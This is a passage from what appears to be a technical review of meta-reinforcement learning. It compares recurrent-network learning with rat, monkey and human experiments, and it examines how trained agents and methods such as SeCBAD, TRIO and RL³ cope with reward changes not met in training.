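At first, the rats usually stayed in a patch until it stopped giving rewards. By days five to seven, they often left the best patch, briefly visited a poorer one and returned, sometimes even after getting a reward in the poorer patch. The researchers fitted a model to estimate how much depletion the rats expected. Its depletion factor started close to 1 and fell toward 0.8.

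The researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline of the brain. They used the activity to decode a switch value, which measures how attractive it is to leave the current patch for another. Two features of this signal changed as the rats learned:

- When a rat returned to a patch it had depleted earlier, the switch value was lower than when the rat had left it. This drop became larger with learning in three of the four rats, and it came before the rat received any outcome.
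- A reward on entering a patch initially lowered the switch value on the following trial. Later in training, the switch value rose even after a reward.

The early drop is good evidence that the rats had learned that patches recover, because they had no new outcome to learn from. The researchers also trained the decoder without the trials on which rats changed patches. The response to reward is less independent of the behavioral model, because the decoder was trained on that model's values for other trials, and those values already included depletion. But the researchers saw a similar change in the main patterns of neural activity without using those values.

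On average, individual neurons encoded value about as strongly late in training as early on. The main change was in how population activity moved from one trial to the next. Sun and colleagues interpret this as slow learning reshaping the dynamics that update values, in line with the meta-RL theory. However, they did not manipulate synapses or silence neurons, so the recordings can't show whether fast updates depended on activity alone.

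### Reversal activity in monkeys

Kim and colleagues compared their networks with two monkeys performing almost the same reversal task. Over eight sessions, each with 24 blocks of 80 trials, electrodes recorded 573 to 1,023 neurons at once in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. The monkeys' neural activity related to a possible reversal followed the same pattern across trials as in the networks.

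The monkeys' neural activity was steady before the options appeared, then changed rapidly as they made a choice. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict these changes from activity at the start of the trial. On blocks not used for training, its predictions were more accurate than those of a control with shuffled starting states on 86% of trials. Information about a possible reversal can therefore persist while the activity carrying it changes. An analysis limited to patterns that stay constant throughout the trial could miss this information.

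The networks resembled the monkeys partly because they were trained with a Bayesian model already known to describe monkeys' choices. The networks' steady period before a choice also depended on extra training to hold their output at zero. The training did not specify the reversal activity, so that similarity is more informative. Kim and colleagues also cite a network trained by reinforcement learning whose activity shifted across trials in a similar way.

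The monkey recordings don't establish where the fast learning occurred. Activity at the start of a trial could carry the estimate forward from the previous trial, or it could reflect synaptic changes caused by the last outcome.

### Two speeds of adaptation in people

People seem to adjust their learning rates both within a task and over repeated visits to it. Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2025), in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, separated the two effects with a fishing game. A player positioned a cage, saw where crabs appeared and moved the cage for the next attempt. The learning rate is the fraction of the distance to the crabs that the player moved the cage.

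The game had six fishing locations. At each visit, the program drew an average crab position, which varied around the center of the screen with variance σₚ². The crabs on each attempt then appeared around this average with variance σₛ². After the first attempt, made from the center, the best learning rate is approximately

α = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₛ²).

The player should move 90% of the way to the crabs if the two variances were 9 and 1, but only 10% if they were 1 and 9. The variances had the same sum at every location, so the first error was equally large on average everywhere. A player could therefore choose the right initial learning rate only by remembering earlier visits.

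In the first experiment, 50 people each made 60 visits of ten attempts. Their learning rates fell by about 0.056 per attempt within a visit, as they became more certain of the average position. They also moved further after the first attempt at low-noise locations than at high-noise ones, but the evidence that this difference grew with experience was inconclusive.

A second experiment with 53 people added 60 visits of only two attempts, which gave more data on initial learning rates. This time, the differences between locations grew significantly over the session. Within visits, people still lowered their learning rates too little, leveling off at about 0.3, whereas the optimal rate keeps falling toward zero.

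Simoens and colleagues scanned the second group's brains. When people arrived at a location, before any crabs appeared, activity patterns in the central orbitofrontal cortex were more similar for locations that required the same learning rate. This relation grew stronger in the second half of the experiment, while the relation between activity and physical location did not. The timing suggests that people retrieved something they had learned about the location, although the scans can't show that the activity set their learning rates.

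A meta-RL agent could produce these results by using the location to set its initial hidden state. A simpler system could instead store one learning rate for each location and adjust it in response to errors, as the model that best described people's choices did.

### Tuning a few parameters instead

Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework* that neuroscientists should prefer the simpler kind of system. They were responding to *Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Wang and Botvinick from the 2018 theory. According to Vriens and colleagues, general recurrent networks have so many free parameters, sometimes billions, that they are hard to interpret in terms of attention, memory or other known functions. Such a model may reproduce behavior without making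 a falsifiable prediction.

Some researchers favor hyperparameter optimization, in which the learning rule stays fixed and the system adjusts a few of its settings, such as the learning rate. One example is the reinforcement meta-learner (RML), which models the medial prefrontal cortex and two groups of neurons, one releasing dopamine and the other norepinephrine. When the rate of reward falls, the cortical module can trigger the release of more of these chemicals. This improves the performance of other modules but carries a penalty, so the system has to learn when the benefit outweighs it. The RML also monitors volatility and adjusts its learning rate in response, as people do. Because each part of the model corresponds to a brain structure or a chemical, researchers can test its predictions about how these interact.

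The objection about parameters is weaker for the networks in the 2018 simulations because, although a 48-unit LSTM has 9,216 recurrent weights, researchers trained them to earn reward rather than to match animal data. But researchers still choose the training tasks, and the volatility simulation shows how much this choice can matter. If a network fails to match an animal, they can blame its training history instead of the theory. To make the theory easier to test, they would need to fix the training tasks in advance, preferably based on what is known about the animal's experience.

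Both approaches predict changes in learning rate, so those changes alone can't distinguish between them. The inferred values in the monkey experiment are harder to explain with a system that only tunes the learning rate of separate estimates, and the rats' response to depletion is harder still. With a learning rate between 0 and 1, a delta rule never lowers its estimate of a port's value after a reward, but the trained rats came to treat a reward as a reason to leave.

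A small model can still describe this behavior if its designer adds the right parameter, as Sun and colleagues did with their depletion factor. They already knew the rule and built it into the model, whereas a general network would have to discover it through training. A small model may therefore be better for measuring what an animal has learned, and a meta-trained network may be better for studying how the animal could have learned it.

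In *Meta-learning: Data, architecture, and both* (2024), Binz and colleagues replied to commentaries on their article. They organized the reply around a tension between data (what a model learns from its training tasks) and architecture (what its designers build into it). The subtitle suggests a compromise in which researchers meta-train networks whose structure follows the anatomy of the brain, which would answer part of the objection. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had already named a more detailed model of the circuits linking cortex and striatum as a goal. Hattori and colleagues took a small step in this direction by using plain recurrent units, since biological neurons do not have an LSTM's internal gates.

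### Separating activity from synapses

Changing an animal's dopamine and observing its next choices can't by itself distinguish fast learning through synaptic change from fast learning through recurrent activity. Wang and Kurth-Nelson showed this by simulating an experiment in which rats chose between a small, certain reward and a large, risky one. In the original experiment, blocking dopamine when the risky option was rewarded made the rats choose it less, and triggering dopamine when it went unrewarded made them choose it more. The simulation produced similar shifts in a network with frozen weights when the researchers altered the prediction error it received as input, whereas the standard explanation for the rats' behavior is that dopamine changed their synapses.

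Altering dopamine while blocking synaptic plasticity would be more informative than altering dopamine alone. If choices still shifted, recurrent activity would be the better explanation. If they did not, fast synaptic learning would be more likely. The block would have to cover both the striatum and the prefrontal cortex, and stop rapid, short-lived synaptic changes as well as the lasting ones that depend on CaMKII.

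Another way to test where an animal stores its estimate of which option is better is to interrupt neural activity after it has learned the estimate but before it chooses again. If the interruption reaches the whole circuit, an estimate held only in activity should disappear, leaving the animal to start again from its general knowledge of the task, while one stored in synapses should survive. The rapid recovery in Hattori and colleagues' mice suggests that the estimate was stored outside the silenced activity, but because only one region was silenced, it could have been held either in synapses or in activity elsewhere in the brain.

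Wang and Kurth-Nelson expect that disrupting dopamine while an animal first learns a two-step task would interfere with its ability to use the task's structure. They also expect that inactivating the prefrontal cortex, or the connected parts of the striatum, would remove the effects of task structure from dopamine signals. Either result would support their account of how the dopamine and prefrontal systems interact, but it would not show that the fast learning happens without synaptic change, because a prefrontal network that learned through rapid changes in its synapses could send the same predictions to dopamine neurons.

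## What happens when rewards change in ways not met in training

A meta-RL agent learns how to adapt from its training tasks, so it may adapt badly when rewards behave differently from anything in those tasks. A test can depart from training in several ways:

- The payoffs change faster or slower than before.
- The payoffs change during an episode, although in training they were always constant.
- The payoffs drift where they used to jump, or jump where they used to drift.
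- The episodes last longer.
- The arms are no longer related as they were. For example, a reward from one arm may no longer be evidence against the other.

Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, trained networks on constant payoffs and then introduced reversals and drift. Tuzsus (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in dynamic environments*, studied training at different speeds of change. Wang and colleagues (2016) broke the relation between the arms. The effect of longer episodes is clearest in prediction, where Genewein and colleagues' networks got worse on longer sequences, partly because their predictions still followed the schedule of changes from training.

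None of these experiments isolates the difference between drift and jumps. Findling and Wyart's experiment with drifting payoffs comes closest, but their networks had trained on constant payoffs, so any change was new to them.

### The cost of expecting the wrong speed

The reversal task described earlier, with arms that give rewards with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, shows how much a wrong expectation can hurt performance. An exact learner that assumes a hazard rate h tracks the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that arm A is better. Each outcome moves the log-odds by ln 4, or about 1.39.

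Suppose the arms have just swapped and the agent is still choosing A. It now gets no reward with probability 0.8 and a reward with probability 0.2. Ignoring the small hazard step, the log-odds change on average by

0.8 × (−1.39) + 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ −0.83 per trial.

The agent changes arms when the log-odds fall below zero. If it assumes h = 0.001, the log-odds are about 6.6 after a long run of rewards, and it takes about eight trials to change arms after a reversal. If it assumes h = 0.05, they are about 2.6, and it takes about three trials. These delays are longer than the runs of five and two losses calculated earlier because the worse arm sometimes gives a reward. The agent loses 0.6 in expected reward on each trial with the wrong arm, so it loses nearly 5 per reversal in the first case and nearly 2 in the second.

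The average loss of reward over many trials is smaller than this suggests. When swaps come every 20 trials, the agent that assumes h = 0.001 has often not reached full confidence before the next swap. The agent that assumes h = 0.05 also loses some reward by changing arms after bad luck. The table includes both effects through a simplified calculation in which each outcome moves the belief one step up or down.

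| Hazard rate the agent assumes | Average reward, true rate 0.05 | Average reward, true rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

When rewards change quickly, an agent that assumes slow changes earns about 0.04 less per trial and does no better than the crude rule of staying after a reward and switching after a loss. When rewards change slowly, an agent that assumes fast changes earns about 0.03 less per trial, because it spends about 6% of its trials on the worse arm. Average reward is therefore not very sensitive to this kind of mismatch. The number of trials an agent takes to change arms after a reversal is a much clearer sign of it.

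Both mismatched agents apply Bayes' rule correctly but are wrong about how often the arms swap. Similarly, a trained network that reacts too slowly to a reversal may have learned to track changes very well in an environment where they are rare.

Training an agent on rewards that change at several speeds gives it a prior that covers all of those speeds. Tuzsus's doctoral thesis reports that recurrent networks became more adaptable when they trained in diverse environments. Networks trained on a mixture of volatilities adjusted both their learning rates and how they explored. The Bayesian account predicts this adjustment only for speeds within the mixture, so a speed faster than any in training would be a harder test.

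Some of this flexibility may not need a mixture. Findling and Wyart note that Foucault and Meyniel's gated networks, trained at one nonzero level of volatility, adjusted their learning rates when tested at others. But those networks may not have estimated the new volatility, since an exact learner with a fixed hazard rate can show the same pattern.

### Reversals after training on constant payoffs

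Findling and Wyart tested whether networks could handle a reversal without being trained on one. They used recurrent networks with 48 units and no gates, and trained 50 networks for each condition. In every training game, one arm, chosen at random, gave a reward with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. These probabilities stayed constant for all 100 trials. The researchers froze the weights after 50,000 games.

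Some of the networks had noise in their hidden activity. On each trial, the units updated as follows:

zₜ = tanh(Wzₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b + σε)

Here z is the hidden state, x contains the previous action and reward, and W, U and b are trained weights. The tanh function maps each unit's total to a value between −1 and 1. The last term, which Findling and Wyart call computation noise, is a new random number with standard deviation σ for each unit on each trial. This noise was present during both training and testing.

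Networks with and without noise performed optimally on the training task. They then played games of 50 trials in which the arms swapped rewards halfway through. Networks with moderate noise (σ of about 0.5) soon switched to the other arm, while noise-free networks were much less likely to do so. Performance after a reversal peaked at moderate noise and declined at higher levels.

The missing rewards did affect the hidden activity of the noise-free networks. Findling and Wyart decoded the previous reward and the current action from the hidden activity, and the reward signal changed sign after the swap in both groups, as expected, since the previous reward is one of the network's inputs. The action signal then changed sign too in the noisy networks, but stayed mostly the same in the noise-free networks.

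An exact learner with the same training would have been just as slow to adapt. Its belief depends on how many more outcomes have favoured one arm than the other. After 25 trials, this lead averages 22.5. After the swap, it shrinks by 0.9 per trial, so it takes about 25 more trials to disappear, by which time the game is over.

This makes the success of the noisy networks harder to explain. They trained on the same tasks, so exact Bayesian inference from the training distribution would have kept them on the old arm too. Instead they switched, which helped them in the test.

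Part of the answer is that training did little to determine how a network responds to a long run of losses. On the better arm, five losses in a row have a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so a network would see such a run only once or twice in its five million training trials, and would almost certainly never see ten in a row. Two networks could therefore do equally well on the training task and still respond quite differently to a reversal.

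Noise also changes what a network has to learn. A noise-free network can settle on an arm after the first few outcomes and ignore the rest with almost no loss of reward. A network with noisy memory can lose track of which arm was better, so it benefits from continuing to use new outcomes. Findling and Wyart similarly argue that corrupting the hidden state forces a network to combine information over time. Noisy memory affects the learner much as changing rewards do, because both make old information gradually less reliable.

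### What the noise does after training

Findling and Wyart removed the noise after training, and in the test the networks took longer to change arms after a reversal. The noise had therefore been helping the networks as they played, not only by shaping their weights during training.

A single unit shows how this could work. Let a positive z mean that the agent chooses arm A and a negative z that it chooses B, with the update

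z ← tanh(2z + s + σε),

where s is 0.5 after an outcome that favours A and −0.5 after one that favours B. Without noise, a long run of rewards from A brings z to 0.99. If A then stops giving rewards altogether, z falls to 0.90, 0.86 and 0.84 over the next three trials, and eventually settles at 0.80. The unit registers the losses, but however many there are, the agent never tries B.

Once A stops giving rewards, z has a tipping point at about 0.59, below which further losses will move it the rest of the way to B. With σ = 0.5, each loss has about a one in five chance of pushing z from 0.80 past this point. While A is still giving rewards, z is close to 0.99 and the tipping point is at −0.59, so the agent would change arms only if the noise took a value more than six standard deviations from its mean. Noise therefore makes the agent leave A almost only after A has stopped giving rewards.

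Findling and Wyart similarly describe noise in their networks as allowing the activity to move between patterns that would otherwise be stable. They also found that the noise had a larger effect when the network made a larger update. They tested the networks on arms whose reward probabilities drifted over 200 trials, twice the length of a training game, and fitted three versions of the delta rule to the networks' choices: one with no noise, one with constant noise, and one with noise proportional to the prediction error. The last fitted best. A direct measurement of the hidden activity showed the same relation between noise and update size.

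In the single-unit example, the shape of tanh is enough to make the effect of noise grow with the size of the update. The function is almost flat near its limits, so a small amount of noise moves z about 13 times as far when z is 0.80 as when it is 0.99. But this can't fully explain the trained networks, because when Findling and Wyart added noise to networks that had trained without it, its effect did not grow with the size of the update. Training with noise must have helped to arrange the weights so that it does, and they say that the precise mechanism still needs to be worked out.

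### Other kinds of randomness

Findling and Wyart compared computation noise with other methods of stopping networks from fitting their training tasks too closely. One was a bonus for varied choices during training, which makes an agent's actions more random but gave no benefit after a reversal. Random choices are therefore not enough for an agent to adapt to a reversal, even though they occasionally reveal the other arm's new reward.

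Dropout, which silences a random set of units during training, helped. The best proportion to silence was 50% for reversals and 80% for a second task, whereas similar levels of computation noise worked in both. Networks trained with dropout performed better once it was switched off, so its benefit came only from its effect on the weights.

In the second task, which did not involve changing payoffs, networks learned which action each of eight cues predicted, then had to choose an action after seeing a sequence of different cues. The noise-free networks used only the first cue. With sequences of five cues, networks with computation noise were correct 87% of the time, compared with 85% for dropout and 92% for the exact Bayesian solution. So in both tasks, the noise-free networks relied on early evidence and neglected later evidence.

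To test learning rates, Findling and Wyart gave the networks games of 100 trials with reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which either stayed constant or swapped every 25 trials. The noisy networks did much better than the noise-free ones when the probabilities swapped. A delta rule fitted to the noisy networks' choices also had a higher learning rate in these games than in the stable ones. For the noise-free networks, the fitted learning rate did not differ between the two kinds of game.

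Findling and Wyart call this a form of meta-learning. But as with Wang and colleagues' restless bandit, the higher rate doesn't show that the networks estimated volatility. Their training included no volatile payoffs, so it didn't favor learning to estimate volatility. A simpler possibility is that surprising outcomes produced larger and noisier updates, and swaps made such outcomes more common.

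The advantage of noise disappeared when networks were trained on the volatile task, which included the changes. Networks with and without noise then performed about equally well, and both kinds adjusted their learning rates. Removing the noise after training now improved performance. Noise therefore seems to help mainly with unfamiliar changes, and to reduce performance somewhat when the changes are familiar. However, the best network design in the study by Tuzsus and colleagues also included noise, even though those networks had trained on drifting payoffs. That noise was designed to grow with the change in hidden activity, so the two results are not directly comparable.

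Noise may have a similar benefit in people. In an online experiment, 198 participants chose between two options whose rewards drifted over time. Those with the lowest estimated noise in their learning earned less than those with moderate noise. This is only a correlation, because researchers can't remove the noise from a person's learning and retest them.

### When the arms are no longer linked

Wang and colleagues trained agents on each of five kinds of two-armed bandit and tested them on all five. In one kind, the arms' reward probabilities were independent. In the other four, they always added up to 1, so a reward from one arm was evidence against the other. These four used probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.75 and 0.25, 0.6 and 0.4, or any pair adding up to 1. Reward probabilities stayed constant within an episode, so the tests covered changes in the relation between the arms and in the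 gap between their probabilities, not changes over time.

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any linked arms | Independent arms | Training on linked arms hurt performance |
| Independent arms | Any linked arms | Worse than agents trained on linked arms |
| 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.75 and 0.25 | Any pair adding up to 1 | Good |
| 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.6 and 0.4 | As good as training on 0.6 and 0.4, or slightly better |
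| 0.6 and 0.4 | Other linked arms | Relatively poor |

A wrong prior accounts for the first two rows. Suppose an agent trained on linked arms finds that arm A gives a reward 70% of the time. It has learned that B must then give one 30% of the time, so it has no reason to try B. If the arms are really independent, with probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, B is better in three cases out of ten. An agent that stays with A earns an average of 0.045 fewer rewards per trial than one that always chooses the better arm, or 4.5 fewer over an episode of 100 trials. An agent trained on independent arms makes the opposite mistake when the arms are linked, testing B separately when it could have inferred B's probability from A's.

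A wrong prior can't explain the last row, because the best strategy is the same for all the linked bandits. As in the reversal task, the agent learns as much from one arm as from the other, so it should count the outcomes that favour each arm and choose the arm with more. The gap between the reward probabilities affects how confident the agent should be, but not which arm it should choose. An exact learner trained on 0.6 and 0.4 would therefore do as well on 0.9 and 0.1 as one trained on those probabilities.

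The agents trained on 0.6 and 0.4 must have learned something other than this rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the original problem may be the cause. The gap between the arms is so small that choosing the better one makes little difference to the reward in any one episode, so the outer loop gets a weak signal. The agents also had little training on the histories typical of easier bandits. Ten rewards in a row from the better arm have a probability of 0.35 when its reward probability is 0.9, but only 0.006 when it is 0.6.

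### Goals outside the training range

The bandit tests change the payoffs but keep the same two choices. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tested larger differences in navigation and in the control of simulated animals to find out whether an agent can eventually solve a task outside its training distribution.

A learning algorithm is consistent if, given unlimited data, it would find the best solution to any task. RL² with frozen weights has no such guarantee. Its hidden state may be unable to represent a new task, and even if it can, the frozen weights may not turn that state into suitable actions. Researchers usually consider methods consistent if they keep updating the weights by gradient descent, although Xiong and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning typically lacks a formal guarantee too.

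They measured how well an agent did in practice with a score:

score = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained)

R_adapted is the reward the meta-trained agent earns after adapting to the new task. R_untrained is the reward a network earns with its initial weights, and R_scratch is the reward it earns after training on the new task alone. A score of 1 means the meta-trained agent does as well as one trained from scratch, and 0 means it does no better than an untrained network.

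In the navigation task, the agent started at the centre of a circle and had to find a goal on its edge. The goals were in one quarter of the circle during training and in another during the test. In the other tasks, a simulated cheetah learned to run at certain speeds and then had to run at different speeds or as far as possible in one direction. The last test switched between the cheetah and a simulated ant.

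| Difference between training and test | Score, frozen weights | Score, weights updated on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| New goal area, with reward based on distance at every step | −0.49 | 0.52 |
| New goal area, with reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| New target speeds | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Running as far as possible instead of at a target speed | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| A different simulated animal | 0.00 | 0.39 |

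These are averages over all the unfamiliar pairs of training and test tasks, with three training runs for each. Updating the weights helped in every case, which suggests that the frozen agents' ability to adapt did not extend far beyond their training tasks.

The comparison is demanding, though, because the network trained from scratch had between two and ten million steps on the new task, while the frozen agent adapts within a few episodes or not at all. A score of zero doesn't mean a new network would have learned more in those few episodes. The score of −0.49 is more striking, since the agent did worse than a network that had learned nothing. An agent that has always found goals on the left may head left when the goal is on the right and end up further away than if it had stayed near the centre.

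Updating the weights restarts the outer loop, so it is no longer fast adaptation in the hidden state. Someone also has to decide when to update them. Xiong and colleagues found that updating all the time could slightly reduce performance on familiar tasks.

### A wrong prior or a gap in training

In a bandit with uncertain rewards, any sequence of rewards and losses could have come from some training task, so Bayes' rule always gives a definite answer, even if that answer leads to poor choices. In the navigation task, by contrast, the reward reveals the exact distance to the goal. An agent trained on goals to the left can move left and find itself at a distance that no training goal could produce. Every training task then has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. The agent's response depends on how the network generalizes, as it does for any history that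 could not have occurred in training.

One way to separate the two explanations is to run the exact solution for the training tasks on the new task and compare it with the trained network. If both fail in the same way, the prior is probably responsible. Genewein and colleagues found such a match in networks trained on one rule for when changes occur. When tested on another rule, the networks kept behaving like the exact method for the first. If the exact solution succeeds where the network fails, as it would for linked arms after training on 0.6 and 0.4, the problem is what the network learned. If the network succeeds where the exact solution fails, as Findling and Wyart's noisy networks did, its success comes from something other than accurate inference.

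For many tasks, no one can calculate the exact solution, but researchers could compare networks trained on the same tasks from different starting weights. A wrong prior should affect all of these networks in much the same way, provided they have learned the training tasks well. If some adapt to a reversal and others don't, the training tasks must not have determined the response.

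## Methods and larger models meant to handle a wider range of changes

Computation noise helped Findling and Wyart's networks adapt to reversals they had never trained on, but it gave them no information about how or when rewards change. Some other methods have the agent calculate when conditions last changed, forecast how they will change, or fall back on an ordinary learning algorithm. Other researchers leave the learning to the network and expand its training or its memory.

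### Inferring how long the current conditions have lasted

An agent that could detect when the payoffs last changed could ignore all earlier trials. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents SeCBAD, a method that estimates when the last change happened from the data. It is meant for tasks in which a hidden condition, such as the direction a robot should run in, stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. Each stable stretch is a segment, and the agent keeps a probability for every possible length of the current segment.

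Let g be the number of outcomes in the current segment so far, and h the hazard rate. When a new outcome r arrives, either the segment has grown by one or a new segment has begun:

P(g + 1, data including r) = P(g, earlier data) · (1 − h) · P(r | last g outcomes)

P(1, data including r) = Σ P(g, earlier data) · h · P(r | no earlier outcomes), summed over all g

Dividing each result by their total turns them into probabilities. (SeCBAD also allows h to depend on how long the segment has lasted.)

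For example, suppose a single arm's reward probability is redrawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at each change, with h = 1/80. The agent has received 20 rewards from 20 pulls and is certain that all 20 pulls belong to the current segment. Then the arm stops giving rewards.

| Losses in a row | Probability that the segment began before the losses | Estimated payoff | Estimate if the payoff could not change |
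|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The third column shows the average of the estimates for all possible segment lengths, weighted by the probability of each length. This average falls below one half at the third loss, while the value in the last column does so at the 21st.

For tasks too complicated for exact formulas, SeCBAD uses trained networks. One infers the hidden condition from the events in a candidate segment. Another predicts the next state and reward under that condition, and its predictions supply the probability of r in the update. A policy network then chooses an action using the inferred condition and its uncertainty. In principle the agent should average over all segment lengths, but at test time Chen and colleagues used only the most probable one.

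Chen and colleagues tested SeCBAD on simulated robots whose target direction, speed or position changed during an episode. Of the methods they compared it with, the one most like a standard meta-RL agent was a recurrent network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This network did fairly well when a single step revealed the new target, but SeCBAD did much better when the target took longer to infer. In one task a four-legged robot had to run in a changing direction, and the recurrent agent soon settled near one spot while SeCBAD followed the target. Chen and colleagues accept that a recurrent network could in theory do the task optimally, because it receives the whole history. As with Duan and colleagues' 50-arm bandits, the outer loop may have failed to find the optimal solution.

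Their most informative experiment varied the number of changes by lengthening episodes from 100 steps to 500 while keeping the average segment length the same. They compared SeCBAD with VariBAD, a meta-RL method that infers one hidden condition for the whole episode. As the number of segments grew, VariBAD's reward per step fell, while SeCBAD's hardly changed. VariBAD learns by reconstructing the whole episode from its current estimate of the hidden condition. In an episode with five segments, only about a fifth of the events belong to the current one, so training pushes the estimate toward an average of all five.

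SeCBAD also controlled the bit rate of video calls over a changing network connection almost as well as an agent that could observe the true network conditions.

The method needs a prior for the segment lengths. In the running task, a constant hazard rate of 1/80 worked about as well as a more accurate prior estimated from simulated episodes.

The prior matters more in a bandit with noisy rewards. Making h ten times smaller adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log-odds against a change. In the reversal task, each loss shifts the log-odds by only 1.39, so the agent would need about two more losses before it changed arms. A running robot gets much clearer evidence at every step, which soon outweighs the prior.

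SeCBAD's other assumptions are harder to relax. It treats each new condition as independent of the old one, so it cannot learn that two arms always swap or that an old condition is likely to return. Its training uses measurements of the hidden condition that are available in a simulator but usually not in the real world. Its networks have only learned to predict events under conditions like those in training, so they might assign a low probability to events under an unfamiliar condition, whatever the segment length.

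### Forecasting a drifting task

When conditions follow a trend, an agent can prepare for the next change before it happens. Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli (2021) present a method for this, called TRIO, in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity*. Each task has a hidden parameter, such as the friction of a golf course, that stays constant within the task but changes between tasks.

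During training, the program draws a random prior for the parameter (a mean and a variance), then draws the parameter from that prior. One network learns to combine the prior with events in the task to produce an updated estimate, and a policy learns to act on the estimate and its uncertainty. The agent is trained on priors that are more or less informative, but never on a sequence of changes.

The sequence appears only at test time. After each task, TRIO fits a curve to all its past estimates of the parameter, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. The curve's prediction for the next task becomes the new prior.

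In a minigolf simulation, the agent lost one point for each stroke that left the ball short of the hole and 100 points for hitting it past the hole. When friction rose and fell in a smooth wave, TRIO scored about as well as a version that received the correct prior for every task. In a second test, friction rose steadily and then dropped suddenly, as if the course had been repaired. TRIO did badly after each drop because it predicted still more friction and hit the ball past the hole, and it needed a few episodes to recover. In a simulated navigation task, sudden jumps in the goal's position caused similar losses.

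RL² and VariBAD inferred each new task from scratch, so they began with soft strokes to gauge the friction. This made sense on a fast course but wasted strokes on a slow one. TRIO both remembers earlier tasks and extrapolates their trend, and either could explain its advantage over them. A recurrent agent that kept its hidden state from one task to the next would have been a fairer comparison.

TRIO requires designers to know the hidden parameter during training and be able to set it. It also requires changes to happen between tasks and follow a pattern the curve can extend. SeCBAD, by contrast, assumes that old conditions don't help predict new ones. A confident forecast helps while the trend lasts, but it can be worse than no forecast when the trend suddenly breaks.

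### Adding ordinary value estimates

SeCBAD and TRIO both depend on networks that have learned how their training tasks behave. *RL^3* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) adds a component that needs no such training. While the agent plays, a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm runs on the same data, starting afresh with each task. It estimates the Q-value of every action, which is the total reward to expect from taking that action and then acting as well as possible.

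The network receives these estimates, a count of how often the agent has tried each action, and its usual history. During training, it learns how much to rely on the estimates. They are inaccurate at first, but with enough data they approach the correct values for any task that stays constant, even one unlike those in training. From then on, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate acts optimally, even if the network has misidentified the task.

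Bhatia and colleagues compared this design with a transformer version of RL². On five-armed bandits with 500 pulls, the two earned almost the same reward, 393.2 with the added estimates and 392.1 without. When the payoffs came from a different distribution than in training, the scores were 434.9 with the estimates and 430.2 without, each with a standard error of 2.8. They included the bandits mainly to check that the extra inputs did no harm.

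Longer and more complex tasks produced larger differences. In randomly generated environments with ten states, the plain transformer did worse as the interaction period grew very long, while RL³ continued to improve. In grid mazes, actions sometimes failed during training because the agent slipped. When most actions were reliable at test, both agents improved, and RL³ gained 80% more points. When slippery tiles were added instead, both lost about the same amount. RL³'s larger gain is expected from its mechanism, because value estimates settle faster when outcomes are less random.

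These tests altered the task only before it began. If rewards change midway, the added estimates could make matters worse. In a bandit, an arm's Q-value is its number of rewards divided by its number of pulls. Bhatia and colleagues prove that an ideal agent needs only this average and the number of pulls if each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0 with a constant probability. They also count it as an advantage that the estimates don't depend on the order of events, but that order matters after a reversal.

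Suppose arm A has given 36 rewards in 40 pulls and its reward probability then drops from 0.9 to 0.1. After n more pulls, its expected average is

(36 + 0.1n) / (40 + n),

which takes 40 pulls to fall to one half. If a few early pulls of arm B gave an average of 0.1, A's expected average never falls below B's, so an agent that trusted the estimates alone could stay with A indefinitely. The count misleads too. It keeps rising after the reversal, which makes the outdated average look more reliable.

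A delta rule with a constant learning rate, or several averages over recent periods of different lengths, would be a better fallback for changing rewards. The network in RL³ also receives the raw history, so it could learn to rely less on an outdated average if its training included reversals. But its ability to handle changing rewards would then again depend on the training tasks.

### Training on more tasks and harder ones

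The most direct response to a narrow training distribution is to widen it. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The tasks have rules about objects, such as that a yellow sphere and a black cube disappear when they come near each other and other objects take their place. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. In training, it gets one to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task and keeps its memory between attempts.

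Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the team tried two ways of selecting useful ones. One compares the agent's score with that of a policy that does nothing, and keeps a task only if they meet certain conditions. The other keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret on the agent's final attempt. With an ordinary recurrent network as its memory, the agent could not adapt in this world, and a transformer did best. On new tasks written by hand, AdA adapted within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players.

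In principle, a learner loses little by starting with such a broad prior. By the bound given earlier, an exact Bayesian learner that considered 10⁴⁰ tasks equally likely would lose at most log₂(10⁴⁰), or about 133 bits, compared with one that knew the task from the start. Six of the longest attempts contain 1,800 time steps, so the average loss would be less than a tenth of a bit per step. The difficulty is training a network to come anywhere near this ideal.

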